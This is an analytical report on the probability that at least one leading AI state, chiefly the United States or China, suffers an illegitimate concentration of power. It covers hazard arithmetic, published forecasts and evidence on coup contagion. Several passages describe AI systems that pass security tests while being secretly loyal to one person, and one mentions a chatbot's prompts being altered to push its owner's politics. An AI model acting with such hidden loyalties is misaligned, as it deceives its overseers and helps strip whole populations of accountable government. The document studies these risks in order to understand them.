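# Correlated Risk of Illegitimate Power Concentration Across the Leading AI States

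## From a risk for each state to the risk for at least one

An illegitimate concentration of power occurs when a person or small group gains or entrenches control of a state outside its lawful and accountable procedures. Military officers can do this through a coup, a sitting leader can take powers the office does not carry, and the head of a company can exploit technology the government depends on. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) study this risk because they expect advanced AI to make this easier. Only a few states lead AI development. Every list of them includes the United States and China, and longer lists add others.

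Each of these leading AI states has some chance of suffering such an event over a given stretch of years, and the at-least-one probability is the chance that one or more of them do. This probability matters even to people who live in none of these states. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, says that very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others, and that whoever seized that country could then in effect control the rest of the world. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more guarded on this step. It notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so a successful power grab in one place may still be a long way from control of everything else.

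The probability that at least one state undergoes an illegitimate concentration of power depends on each state's risk and on whether the events tend to occur together. If they do, the risks are correlated, and a calculation that treats the states as independent gives the wrong probability.

### What counts as an event

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. It defines concentration as extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition concerns global harm. Illegitimate concentration of power in a single state is a lower bar,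 since it requires control of only that state and AI need not be the means. The three components still help to sort cases. For example, a junta that takes the capital and loses it within days has acquired power without entrenching it.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as any illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. This definition leaves out some illegitimate concentrations of power. It excludes leaders who seize extra powers for themselves, because the target must be the chief executive, and Powell and Thyne struck 52 such cases from their list of candidates. It would also exclude the head of an AI company who took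 over a government, because the perpetrator must belong to the state.

In a self-coup, a leader who holds office lawfully seizes powers the office does not have. To identify one, the political scientists Chin and Wright, writing after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, look for a concrete, illegal action by the incumbent against others in the regime, such as the courts or parliament. They record 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of conventional coup attempts. Yoon's attempt failed even though elite military units moved to occupy key institutions, according to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg. The members of parliament who were present voted unanimously against him, and martial law ended within hours. Chin and Wright also list Donald Trump's pressure on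 officials to overturn the result of the 2020 presidential election. Neither case counts as an event when estimating the probability, because neither leader gained the control he sought.

Chin and Wright exclude changes that follow the constitution. They considered Evo Morales's court-approved extension of Bolivia's presidential term limits in 2017 a possible blow to democracy but not a coup. Such cases are autocratisation, the gradual loss of democratic or accountable rule without a single seizure of power. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, treat autocratisation as a matter of degree and say it can occur in both democracies and autocracies. They call it democratic recession when a democracy declines, democratic breakdown when it becomes an autocracy, and autocratic consolidation when an authoritarian regime loses whatever democratic traits it had.

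It is hard to assign a probability to autocratisation because a slow decline has no clear date. One workable rule is to treat the decline as raising the chance of illegitimate power concentration, and to count that event as having occurred once lawful procedures can no longer remove the people in control. Forecasters may still apply this rule differently to individual cases, and so report different probabilities even if they expect the same things to happen.

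### What would count in China

This difficulty is greatest for China, where the Communist Party already rules alone. If one-party rule were the event, it would have happened in 1949, leaving nothing to forecast. But control of the party could still change, so two developments would count: a move from rule by a party leadership to entrenched personal rule, and a seizure of the party-state by another group, such as a faction of officers, outside the party's own procedures. Of Lührmann and Lindberg's terms, autocratic consolidation comes closest to the move to personal rule.

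Some analysts think that this move is well under way. According to an essay in the Journal of Democracy, Xi Jinping's purges mark a shift from the oligarchic balance of the period after Mao towards a personalist dictatorship built on absolute obedience. *Command without Trust* (2026), from the Swedish research institute ISDP, describes the investigation announced on 24 January 2026 into General Zhang Youxia, the most senior uniformed officer and by reputation Xi's closest military ally. By October, Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reported, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had shrunk from seven members in 2022 to Xi and one general, and Xi was heading for a fourth term at the 2027 party congress with no successor in sight. In the same report, researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute warn against mistaking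 Xi's dominance for omnipotence, because a party of about a hundred million members is difficult to control. Xi himself has complained that officials proclaim loyalty and then act on their own.

The purges are good evidence that Xi can remove his colleagues, but weaker evidence that they, or the officers who replace them, could never remove him. Stead and Hobbs distinguish the two with their concept of unitary leadership. Heads of state have historically relied on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could mount a challenge, and AI might let a leader do without them. By that standard, entrenched personal rule in China begins when the leader no longer needs any coalition that could depose him, and a fourth term would not be enough by itself. A forecaster who sets a lower threshold and decides that Xi has already crossed it must put China's probability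 at or near 100%, which puts the probability for at least one state near 100% too, whatever happens in the United States.

Even with the line settled, outsiders may struggle to tell when someone crosses it. *Cheka with Chinese Characteristics*, from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that after Zhang's fall they could only guess whether the cause was corruption, a plot against Xi or a quarrel over plans for Taiwan. Powell and Thyne exclude alleged plots from their data partly because governments have reason to invent them. A successful seizure by another group would probably be visible as a change of leader, but entrenchment by the current leader might become clear only years later, so a record of events in China could understate the risk for a time.

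### Why AI may raise the risk

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought's central argument is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence, because a ruler could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. This would weaken a check on power, since Chin and Wright trace most failed self-coups to defections by military and party elites. Forethought adds that the head of an AI project could build systems that pass their security tests but are secretly loyal to one person, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The argument applies to both democracies and autocracies, so it bears on China as well as the United States. Its conditions were not met when the report appeared in April 2025. AI would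 have to be far more capable than anything then available, and the routes that rely on replacing people or on secret loyalties would also require armies or ministries to deploy it widely. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power could stay dispersed even then, for instance if commercial competition keeps equally capable systems in many hands.

### Hazard and national probability

Forecasters who deal with events in time usually start from the hazard, the rate at which an event happens per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Write h(t) for a state's hazard at time t. In a short interval of length d, the state suffers the event with a probability of about h(t) × d, and gets through with a probability of about 1 − h(t) × d. To get through the whole window it must get through every interval in turn, so the chances of getting through multiply. As the intervals shrink, their product approaches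 exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the window. The chance of the event is what remains:

p = 1 − exp(−H)

The result p is the national probability, the total chance that one named state suffers the event in the window, whatever the cause. If a US estimate leaves out the chance that an event in China sets off one in the United States, it is too low to be the national probability, and the arithmetic below does not hold for it.

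A national probability of 10% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, and one of 20% to about 0.223. The two measures are nearly equal for small risks but diverge as the risk grows. For example, doubling the hazard throughout the window would raise a state's 20% probability to 36% rather than 40%, because its chance of avoiding the outcome would fall from 0.8 to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

### The independence formula

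Two events are independent when news of one gives no reason to change the estimate for the other. In that case the chance that both states escape is the product of their separate chances of escaping, and the same holds for any number of states if their events are all independent of one another. With national probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the at-least-one probability under independence is

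1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the United States has a 10% chance of the event and China a 20% chance over the same window. The 10% follows a published estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson, and the 20% is an assumption for illustration. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 28%. Adding the cumulative hazards gives the same result, because they sum to about 0.33 and 1 − exp(−0.33) is about 28%. The length of the window doesn't affect the calculation, as long as it is the same for both figures.

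### How far dependence can move the total

Imagine 1,000 possible courses that the window could take. The United States suffers the event in 100 of them and China in 200. Adding the two gives 300, but this counts twice every course in which both suffer it, so those courses must be subtracted once. The probability that at least one country suffers the event in the window is therefore 30% minus the probability that both do. This holds however the two countries' risks are related.

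The probability of an illegitimate power concentration in both states must be between 0% and 10%, the smaller of the two states' individual risks. The probability of one in at least one state is therefore between 20% and 30%.

| Relation between the events | Both probability | At-least-one probability | Chance of a US event, given one in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 30% | 0% |
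| Independent | 2% | 28% | 10% |
| Partial overlap | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| Full overlap | 10% | 20% | 50% |

With full overlap, every American event comes with a Chinese one, while half of the Chinese events still happen alone. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the risk for at least one state by up to 8 points and understate it by at most 2. The possible understatement is smaller because both risks are small, so independence already puts the chance of both events at only 2%, which leaves little room for it to be lower.

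A statistician would express the same thing with the correlation coefficient, r, of the two events, each scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The probability of both is p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), which here is 0.02 + 0.12r. In this case r can range only from about −0.17 to 0.67. It cannot reach 1 because two events with different probabilities cannot always occur together. A correlation of 0.2 would lower the at-least-one probability from 28% to 25.6%. If the events are independent, changing China's probability from 20% to 10% lowers the at-least-one probability to 19%, and changing it to 30% raises it to 37%. In this example, uncertainty about each state's risk can easily matter more than uncertainty about how the risks are linked.

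A lower probability that at least one state suffers the event is not necessarily better news. The expected number of states that suffer it is 0.3 in every row of the table. With more overlap, the event occurs in fewer possible futures, but it more often affects both states when it does. Stead and Hobbs observe that challenges from rival countries have often triggered changes of leadership. A world in which both leading AI states have fallen to small groups may offer less of that correction than a world in which only one has. A government planning for the worst outcome would therefore want to know the probability that both states suffer the event, as well as the probability that at least one does.

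The same limits apply to any number of states. The risk for at least one state is never below the largest single national risk, and never above the sum of all of them (or 100%, if the sum is greater). If a third state is added with an invented risk of 5%, assuming independence gives 31.6%, the floor stays at 20%, and the ceiling rises to 35%. The independence assumption could now overstate the risk by up to 11.6 points or understate it by up to 3.4, so it matters more as the list of states grows.

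### Where dependence comes from

Four kinds of connection between states can make the probability of an event in both differ from 2%. A common shock is one outside event that can bring down several states at once. Shared uncertainty is an unknown fact that applies to all the states, so their risks are high or low together. Contagion occurs when an event in one state changes the hazard in another. Strategic interdependence means that a state's hazard depends on what its rival does or is expected to do, even before any event has happened.

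## Published risk estimates for the United States and China

The independence formula requires a probability for each country. Researchers and forecasters have published several relevant estimates for the United States but hardly any for China, and few of these estimates describe the same event.

### Davidson's 10%

The 10% for the United States comes from Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought and co-author of its report on AI-enabled coups. He gave the number in two podcast interviews in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, the host asked about the next 30 years, and Davidson guessed about 10%. He would have said perhaps 2% based only on existing political trends, ignoring AI. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he gave the same 10% without a time window and called it "very made up".

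Taken at face value, these guesses imply that AI multiplies the cumulative hazard by about five, from 0.02 to 0.105. The 10% may or may not include the 2%. If it covers only coups that depend on AI, and the ordinary political risk is independent, the national probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%.

On Davidson's view, most of the 10% risk over 30 years falls within a few years, but nobody knows which ones. Spread evenly, the 10% would mean about 1.7% over five years, but he declined to put a number on the next five. He said he would see no risk on that timescale if AI could not speed up its own development. In his fast scenario, AI automates AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligent systems a year later, and a political takeover follows a year after that. He also expects the danger to pass. Once AI systems run much of the government, economy and armed forces,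 a coup could become much harder than it is today if their builders have designed them to preserve the balance of power.

Davidson explained his estimate on AXRP. He thinks it fairly likely that a handful of companies will develop superintelligent AI, with few effective checks on their chief executives, and that those executives will use AI to increase their own influence at the margin. As an example, he cites Elon Musk's changes to the prompts of the chatbot Grok, which made it promote political views Musk likes. Davidson is less sure that an executive would build secret loyalties into AI systems, or that the world would still have no safeguards against this when it became possible. He is also unsure that the plan would work. He summarised these doubts as perhaps two steps at 40% each, which put him "in this rough range" of 10%.

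Two steps at 40% each give 16%. The product falls to 10% only if the developments he considers fairly likely have a joint probability of about 60%, a figure he did not state. The gap between 10% and 16% is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but the estimate is clearly a rounded impression, and a forecaster could use the same reasoning to reach a number 50% higher.

### Two routes inside one country

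While discussing his estimate, Davidson noticed that it might be too low. A coup could come from the head of an AI company or from the head of state, and he wondered whether he should add the two probabilities. This is the at-least-one problem again, applied to two routes within one country instead of two countries.

Suppose there are two routes, and each requires two steps with a 40% chance apiece, so each route has a 16% chance of succeeding. Adding these gives 32%, which is right only if the routes exclude each other. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84 × 0.84, or 29.4%. Now suppose both routes depend on the country failing to put safeguards on AI in time, which has a 40% chance, and each then has a separate 40% chance of succeeding. The total is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 25.6%.

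Davidson's account supports both patterns. He expects the government either to take control of how companies' AI is used or to leave power with the companies, which makes the routes alternatives and brings the total closer to the sum. But he also told the Future of Life Institute that American law now barely constrains AI companies and that the country is doing a poor job of constraining the president. Weak safeguards would help both a president and a chief executive, so the routes may well succeed or fail together.

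The equal 16% figures are a simplification, because the two routes are not equally hard. A company head would have to get hidden loyalties into hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and the armed forces inspected the designs, which Davidson thinks may turn out to be impossible. A president could openly ask for robots that obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson believes current law might allow this.

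The choice of American estimate affects the combined risk. If China's risk is 20% and the two countries' risks are independent, the probability of an illegitimate power concentration in at least one of them is 28% with an American risk of 10%, 32.8% with 16%, and 40.5% with 25.6%. That 12.5-point range is wider than the 8 points by which positive correlation between the two risks could lower the 28% figure.

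### Forecasting platforms

Forecasters have also put numbers on the future of American democracy, mostly without reference to AI. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected nine such forecasts as they stood on 8 October 2025. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a follow-up on the same forum, checked them again on 5 March 2026. They come from Metaculus, where people post probabilities and no money changes hands, from Manifold, which uses play money, and from the real-money market Polymarket. Five of them come closest to the subject:

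| Question | Platform | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
| The Economist stops classing the US as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| US is no longer a liberal democracy when Trump's term ends | Manifold | 39% | 60% |
| Trump's second term is the end of democracy "as we know it" | Manifold | 48% | 23% |

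The last two forecasts moved by more than 20 points in opposite directions over the same five months. The question about liberal democracy shifted 18 points after a proposal to change the rules for settling it, so the shift is weak evidence of how traders saw the country. The follow-up lists the last question at 26% in October, but a commenter recalled a value in the 40s, which matches the original post.

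The question closest to a self-coup is whether Trump will keep power past 2028, which forecasters put at 3%. It covers only one leader and one date, and it might also count a legitimate outcome, such as a third term won lawfully after a constitutional amendment. A commenter on the 2025 post, who says he was once Manifold's top trader, suggested asking whether Trump would be president on 1 March 2029 without an amendment.

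Lionel Page and Robert Clemen examined more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade and found that markets on events far in the future priced unlikely events too high and likely events too low. Traders may have little incentive to correct such prices. Someone who thinks a 5% contract should cost 1% must tie up 95 cents for years to earn five, and a savings account may pay more. As a commenter pointed out, this bias means that the true probability of an event priced at a few per cent would be lower than the price. The 2026 post instead cites the mispricing as a reason to think that markets understate democratic decline. That argument also fails for Metaculus, because its users stake no money.

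Risk estimates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In January 2025, on Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy*, 66 forecasters gave the United States an 82.4% chance of remaining one until 2030, 73% until 2040 and 60% until 2050. The question appears to rest on the classification by V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, and V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) withdrew that status for the first time in over 50 years. An event with a 17.6% chance over five years had happened in the first year. This one result does not discredit the forecasters, because events at that probability should happen about one time in six. But anyone using the forecast to estimate the risk of illegitimate power concentration would now have to put that risk at 100%, even though the United States has not suffered such a concentration in the sense used here, since nobody yet controls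 the country beyond the reach of elections and courts.

### Surveys of experts

The survey question closest to the event comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. For *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the group surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026 and asked each to divide 100% among four descriptions of the United States in 2032. On average, they gave 24% to free elections with strong checks on those in power, 41% to free elections with moderate checks, 27% to unfair elections with weak checks, and 8% to a system in which leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks.

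That last description is close to the rule that the event has occurred once lawful procedures can no longer remove the people in control. The 27% does not meet that rule, but a forecaster using a looser one could add it and reach 35%. As many as 41% of respondents already place the country in the category of unfair elections and weak checks, so under the looser rule many of them would be reporting an event that has already happened.

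The 8% is four times Davidson's guess for ordinary politics, though it covers a period one fifth as long. Pessimism may explain part of the difference. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts predict more bad events than occur, and it publishes corrected versions of their forecasts for individual events, but it reports the 8% uncorrected. The panel also leans left, with 8.5 Democrats for every Republican among the political scientists, according to the 2026 forum post. An average of 8% could also result from most respondents saying 2% or 3% and a minority saying 40%.

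Bright Line Watch also runs a Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, with 39 questions about specific events for each two-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the index rises as forecasters raise the probabilities on its questions. The expected level for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%. This is not a 39% chance of dictatorship, because the index covers events that differ widely in severity and likelihood. They include mass pardons of the president's associates, which forecasters put at 95%, and the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court), for which forecasts range from 4% to 11%.

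The index is more useful for single steps toward a self-coup, such as an official ordering law enforcement not to enforce a court ruling. The Metaculus forecasters put the probability of such an order in 2027–2028 at 45%, while estimates from the corrected expert forecast and three AI forecasting systems range from 11% to 24%. Since well-regarded methods differ this much on a defined event in the next two years, a precise figure for a vaguer event over 30 years deserves little trust.

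*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for the whole world, not for individual states. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. The category nearest to this subject is power centralisation, which the study describes as AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. They put the chance that it causes catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 18% (confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if institutions carry on as usual, and at 11% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Each expert rated only the risks within their own expertise, so fewer than 272 people contributed to these two probabilities.

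The study defines catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as authoritarian lock-in. A company that used its hold on AI to extract more than $100 billion could meet that standard without controlling any government, but a president who seized power without bloodshed might not meet it within five years. The chance of a power seizure in at least one leading AI state could therefore be higher or lower than 18%.

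The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of its 24 risks. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely of the 18.

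### The missing figure for China

Davidson thinks China is in more danger than the United States but gives no number. He said on AXRP that China and Russia are eventually "at very large risk" of an executive coup, his term for a self-coup, because their leaders have already completed at least the first half of the steps. He added that in China it might look more like cementing the existing system than like a coup. He told the Future of Life Institute that one way this could happen is for China to develop AI as powerful as America's a few years later and for Xi Jinping to use it to make his control permanent.

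As an illustration, if China has already completed one of two steps that each have a 40% probability, its remaining risk is 40%. The 20% assumed for China is low by comparison. With a 10% American risk, the probability of a power concentration in at least one of the two countries would be 46% if the risks were independent, and between 40% and 50% however they were related. But Davidson offered his 40% steps as a rough account of the American case, and "in the fullness of time" may reach well beyond 30 years.

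The platforms and surveys above do not fill the gap. The two forum posts list only questions about the United States. Bright Line Watch's experts have rated democracy in other countries, but their July 2026 forecasts cover only the United States. A forecast of when Xi will leave office would not be enough, because illegitimate power concentration depends on whether anyone in the party could still remove him. Outsiders might not know that for years, so a prediction market would struggle to resolve the question.

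### Why the figures cannot simply be multiplied

The published estimates differ in what happens, where, over how long, and whether AI has to be involved:

| Estimate | Event | Place | Window | AI required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States | 30 years | Yes |
| Davidson, 2% | Coup from existing political trends | United States | 30 years | No |
| Bright Line Watch, 8% | Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | United States | State of affairs in 2032 | No |
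| Metaculus, 17% | The Economist stops classing the country as a democracy | United States | Before 2030 | No |
| Saeri and colleagues, 18% | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | World | 2025–2030 | Yes |

Four of the five rows concern the same country. Putting two of them into the independence formula would treat two estimates of one risk as two separate risks. Davidson's 10% and the political scientists' 8% would give 1 − 0.9 × 0.92, or 17.2%, which is higher than either estimate and has no valid interpretation. A forecaster should first adjust such estimates so that they describe the same thing, then choose one or average them. The global figure doesn't belong in the formula either, because it already includes harm arising in the United States or China.

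Converting the two estimates to the same time window does not make them comparable. If the political scientists' 8% applied afresh to every six-year period, the risk over 30 years would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. Davidson's 10%, spread evenly over 30 years, would be about 2% over six years. The estimates would differ by roughly a factor of four over either period. Neither conversion is sound, because the 2032 figure partly reflects one president and one election in 2028, whereas Davidson's reflects technology that may not exist by then. The survey also describes a condition in a single year, so it would miss a group that seized power in 2028 and lost it in 2031.

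Estimates of coup risk may also leave out some routes to illegitimate power concentration. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's coup report with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, described an America that still holds elections after AI has made most people's labour worthless. Without anyone seizing power at a particular moment, AI systems from large technology companies come to steer the choice of candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a few rich people settle foreign policy and investment. She gives no probability for this scenario, but she puts more weight than Davidson does on economic power and control over information, relative to outright power grabs. The scenario counts as an illegitimate concentration of power only if elections can no longer remove the people who make the decisions. In that case, Davidson's 10% leaves out part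 of the national probability.

To make the formula usable, a forecaster would ask the same people about both countries, use one definition and one end date, and count AI among the possible causes. Asking them how much news of a seizure of power in Beijing would change their estimate for Washington would then give the joint probability directly.

### Which states to count, and how many

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models, but a longer list of leading AI states could include Britain and France. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and the French company Mistral trains its own models, though these trail the frontier. A list based on computing power would also need a rule for data centres located in one country and owned by a company from another. Davidson puts Russia beside China for the danger of a self-coup,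 but that danger does not make Russia a leading AI state.

How many countries to list depends on the reason for counting them, and Davidson gives two. Someone concerned with who controls the long-run future would care mostly about the most powerful states, because a dictator elsewhere would probably not gain a large share of that future. Someone concerned with the people living under the regime would count every country. Davidson adds that a minor dictator might secure his position permanently by striking a deal with a great power.

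The choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose every listed state has a 10% risk. The table gives the total if the risks are independent and the total under one kind of shared uncertainty. In the second case, there is a 50% chance that AI can replace soldiers and officials. If it can, each state has a 20% risk, independent of the others. Otherwise, no state has any risk.

| States on the list | Lowest possible | Shared uncertainty | Independent | Highest possible |
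|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 24.4% | 27.1% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 33.6% | 41% | 50% |

Shared uncertainty about whether AI can replace soldiers and officials lowers the total by one point with two states, which a forecaster could ignore, but by more than seven points with five. The effect grows because each added state contributes its own chance of an event only in the half of possible futures where AI can replace soldiers and officials.

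Assuming equal risks only simplifies the calculation. If three more states, each with an invented risk of 5%, are added to the United States at 10% and China at 20%, the chance of an illegitimate power concentration in at least one state rises from 28% to 38.3% under independence. The possible range widens from 20–30% to 20–45%. The added 10.3 points are futures in which it happens in at least one of the three smaller states but not in the United States or China. For a reader worried about one group dominating the world, those futures matter much less than the original 28%.

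## Coups since 1950 and whether they spread

Coups have the longest record of any form of illegitimate power concentration, so they provide the best evidence on contagion between states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 failed and successful attempts worldwide since 1950. Attempts cluster in time and place. *Revisiting Coup Contagion*, a 2023 Foreign Policy Research Institute paper by the political scientist Jonathan Powell and two colleagues, counts at least 214 attempts in Africa since 1960, 106 of them successful. The year 2021 had as many attempts as the previous six years combined.

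Contagion would produce clusters like these, but so would conditions that neighbouring states share, such as poverty or war, or a common shock such as a global recession. Social scientists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart Galton's problem. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) explain in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* that if coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a coup in Latin America will be followed soon by another in the region ten times as often as a coup in Europe will, even if plotters ignore coups abroad.

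### The early studies

Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, ran the first systematic test of whether coups spread, using a global sample. They fitted three statistical models to yearly counts of successful and failed military coups from 1946 to 1970, for the world and for several regions. A Poisson model, which assumes that coups occur independently at a constant rate, fitted some regions less well than a "contagious Poisson" model, which lets the rate vary. The third, a Gaussian model, relates each year's count to earlier counts, and they found that the two were correlated. Li and Thompson concluded that coups affect the later probability of coups elsewhere, and suggested that news travelling through global and regional networks encourages officers to act.

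Both results could occur without contagion. A region in a turbulent decade will have high coup counts in consecutive years whether or not its coups are connected. Regional counts also cannot show whether a second coup happened in the same country as the first or in a different one.

Later researchers studied single regions and disagreed about whether coups spread. According to Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), by Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, James Lutz and Tormod Lunde found that a recent coup in one African country made coups in neighbouring countries more likely. Lunde's data covered 47 states from 1955 to 1984. But Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán studied 106 years of Latin American history and found that a coup in one country made coups in neighbouring countries less likely. They speculated that rulers took a neighbour's coup as a warning and watched their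 own officers more closely.

The findings may differ because Africa and Latin America are different. But Miller and colleagues point out that the studies also used different methods. Lutz and Lunde controlled for various national conditions but not for the time period, whereas Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán controlled for both. A researcher who doesn't control for the time period can mistake a decade when coups were common everywhere for one when they spread from country to country.

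### Testing every model at once

Anyone testing for contagion must decide how long a coup's influence lasts, which countries it can reach, and which other causes of coups to hold constant. Researchers can reasonably make different choices, and these can reverse the result. Extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer developed in the 1980s, addresses this by estimating every combination of choices and examining the full range of results.

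Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, used extreme bounds analysis to assess 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries. They included the most widely used variables, such as income, economic growth, democracy and previous coups, in every model. To test each further factor, they ran a separate regression with every possible combination of up to three of the remaining factors. With 58 factors remaining, this takes more than 32,000 regressions for each factor tested.

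Under Leamer's original rule, a factor is robust only if the lowest estimate of its effect minus two standard deviations has the same sign as the highest estimate plus two standard deviations. A single odd model among thousands is enough to fail a factor. The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed instead calling a factor robust if at least 90% of the full distribution of its estimated effect lies on one side of zero. Stricter versions of his rule require 95%.

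Miller and colleagues applied the technique to contagion, using Powell and Thyne's list of coups from 1950 to 2010 to test whether successful coups elsewhere raised the chance of an attempt in a given country in a given year. Every model adjusted for region and year, because coups can be common in a region or period without one causing another. They varied sixteen other choices. Fourteen had two options, the treatment of democracy had three, and the time over which a coup could have influence had four (one, two, five or ten years). Together these gave 196,608 models of contagion within regions. Repeating the analysis for countries linked by borders, distance, alliances, trade and language brought the total to nearly 1.2 million.

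Only 2.1% of the models showed a positive and statistically significant effect. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in independent tests at the usual threshold. The average effect within regions was slightly negative. When Miller and colleagues predicted successful coups instead of attempts, 95.3% of the estimates were negative and 40.2% were significantly so, which fits the Latin American result better than the African one. The evidence against contagion was weakest in models that weighted countries by how much they trade with each other, where 80% of the estimates were positive, although only about one in six was significant.

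The same technique detected the spread of protests and democratic transitions, so the null result for coups is not due to a general inability to detect spread. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to who takes part. Crowds of strangers need an example to copy and a sign that others will turn out, and foreign events can supply both. A few senior officers planning a coup can talk to each other directly, already know how to use force, and judge their chances by the loyalties inside their own army.

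These models measure the average influence of all coups. If one coup in fifty inspired imitators and the rest inspired nobody, the average would be close to zero and would not show the exception.

### Africa since 2020

The recent African coups offer a test that none of these studies could include. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, Ben Hammou and Powell counted eleven successful coups and five failed ones on the continent from 2020 to December 2025. The successful coups were in nine countries, with two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Another attempt failed in Niger on 29 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, young soldiers from the front lines fought near the airport, the presidential palace and the state broadcaster in Niamey, and loyalists regained control only with the help of Russian forces. That makes at least seventeen attempts in under seven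 years, or about two and a half a year. The average since 1960 is a little over three a year, so the recent wave is large only compared with the quiet years just before it.

Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, attributes nine coup attempts in twelve months to coincidence, arguing that countries already prone to coups happened to have them in the same period. The record supports him on which countries had coups. Powell and his colleagues at the Foreign Policy Research Institute describe Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan as among the poorest countries in the world, with histories of coups, and Mali and Burkina Faso were also fighting jihadist insurgencies. But Powell and his colleagues object that conditions like poverty change too little from year to year to explain why Africa had almost no coups between 2015 and 2018 and then so many.

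The punishment for coups did change. After the coups in Zimbabwe in 2017 and Sudan in 2019, and the military takeover in Chad in 2021, the African Union did not follow its practice of suspending the country immediately. Officers in Guinea-Bissau seized power in November 2025 and promised to hand it back within a year. A year later they were still in charge and had postponed the elections indefinitely, according to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026).

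Singh agrees that norms against coups have eroded, so he and Powell disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. If officers stage a coup because they saw officers in another country get away with one, the first coup made the second more likely. This is contagion, even though the second group learned nothing about tactics. If foreign governments stopped punishing coups for reasons unrelated to the first coup, the officers are responding to a shared cause. Both explanations predict more coups in the same years, so we can't tell them apart by counting coups.

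Benin shows how hard it is to separate contagion from shared causes. Surveys by Afrobarometer, a polling network, found that support for army rule there was below 11% in the round ending in 2013, 19% by 2021, and about a third in the latest round. Soldiers then tried to seize power in December 2025, after successful coups in neighbouring Niger and Burkina Faso. This sequence fits contagion, but jihadist violence, which affects northern Benin as well as both neighbours, could also have contributed.

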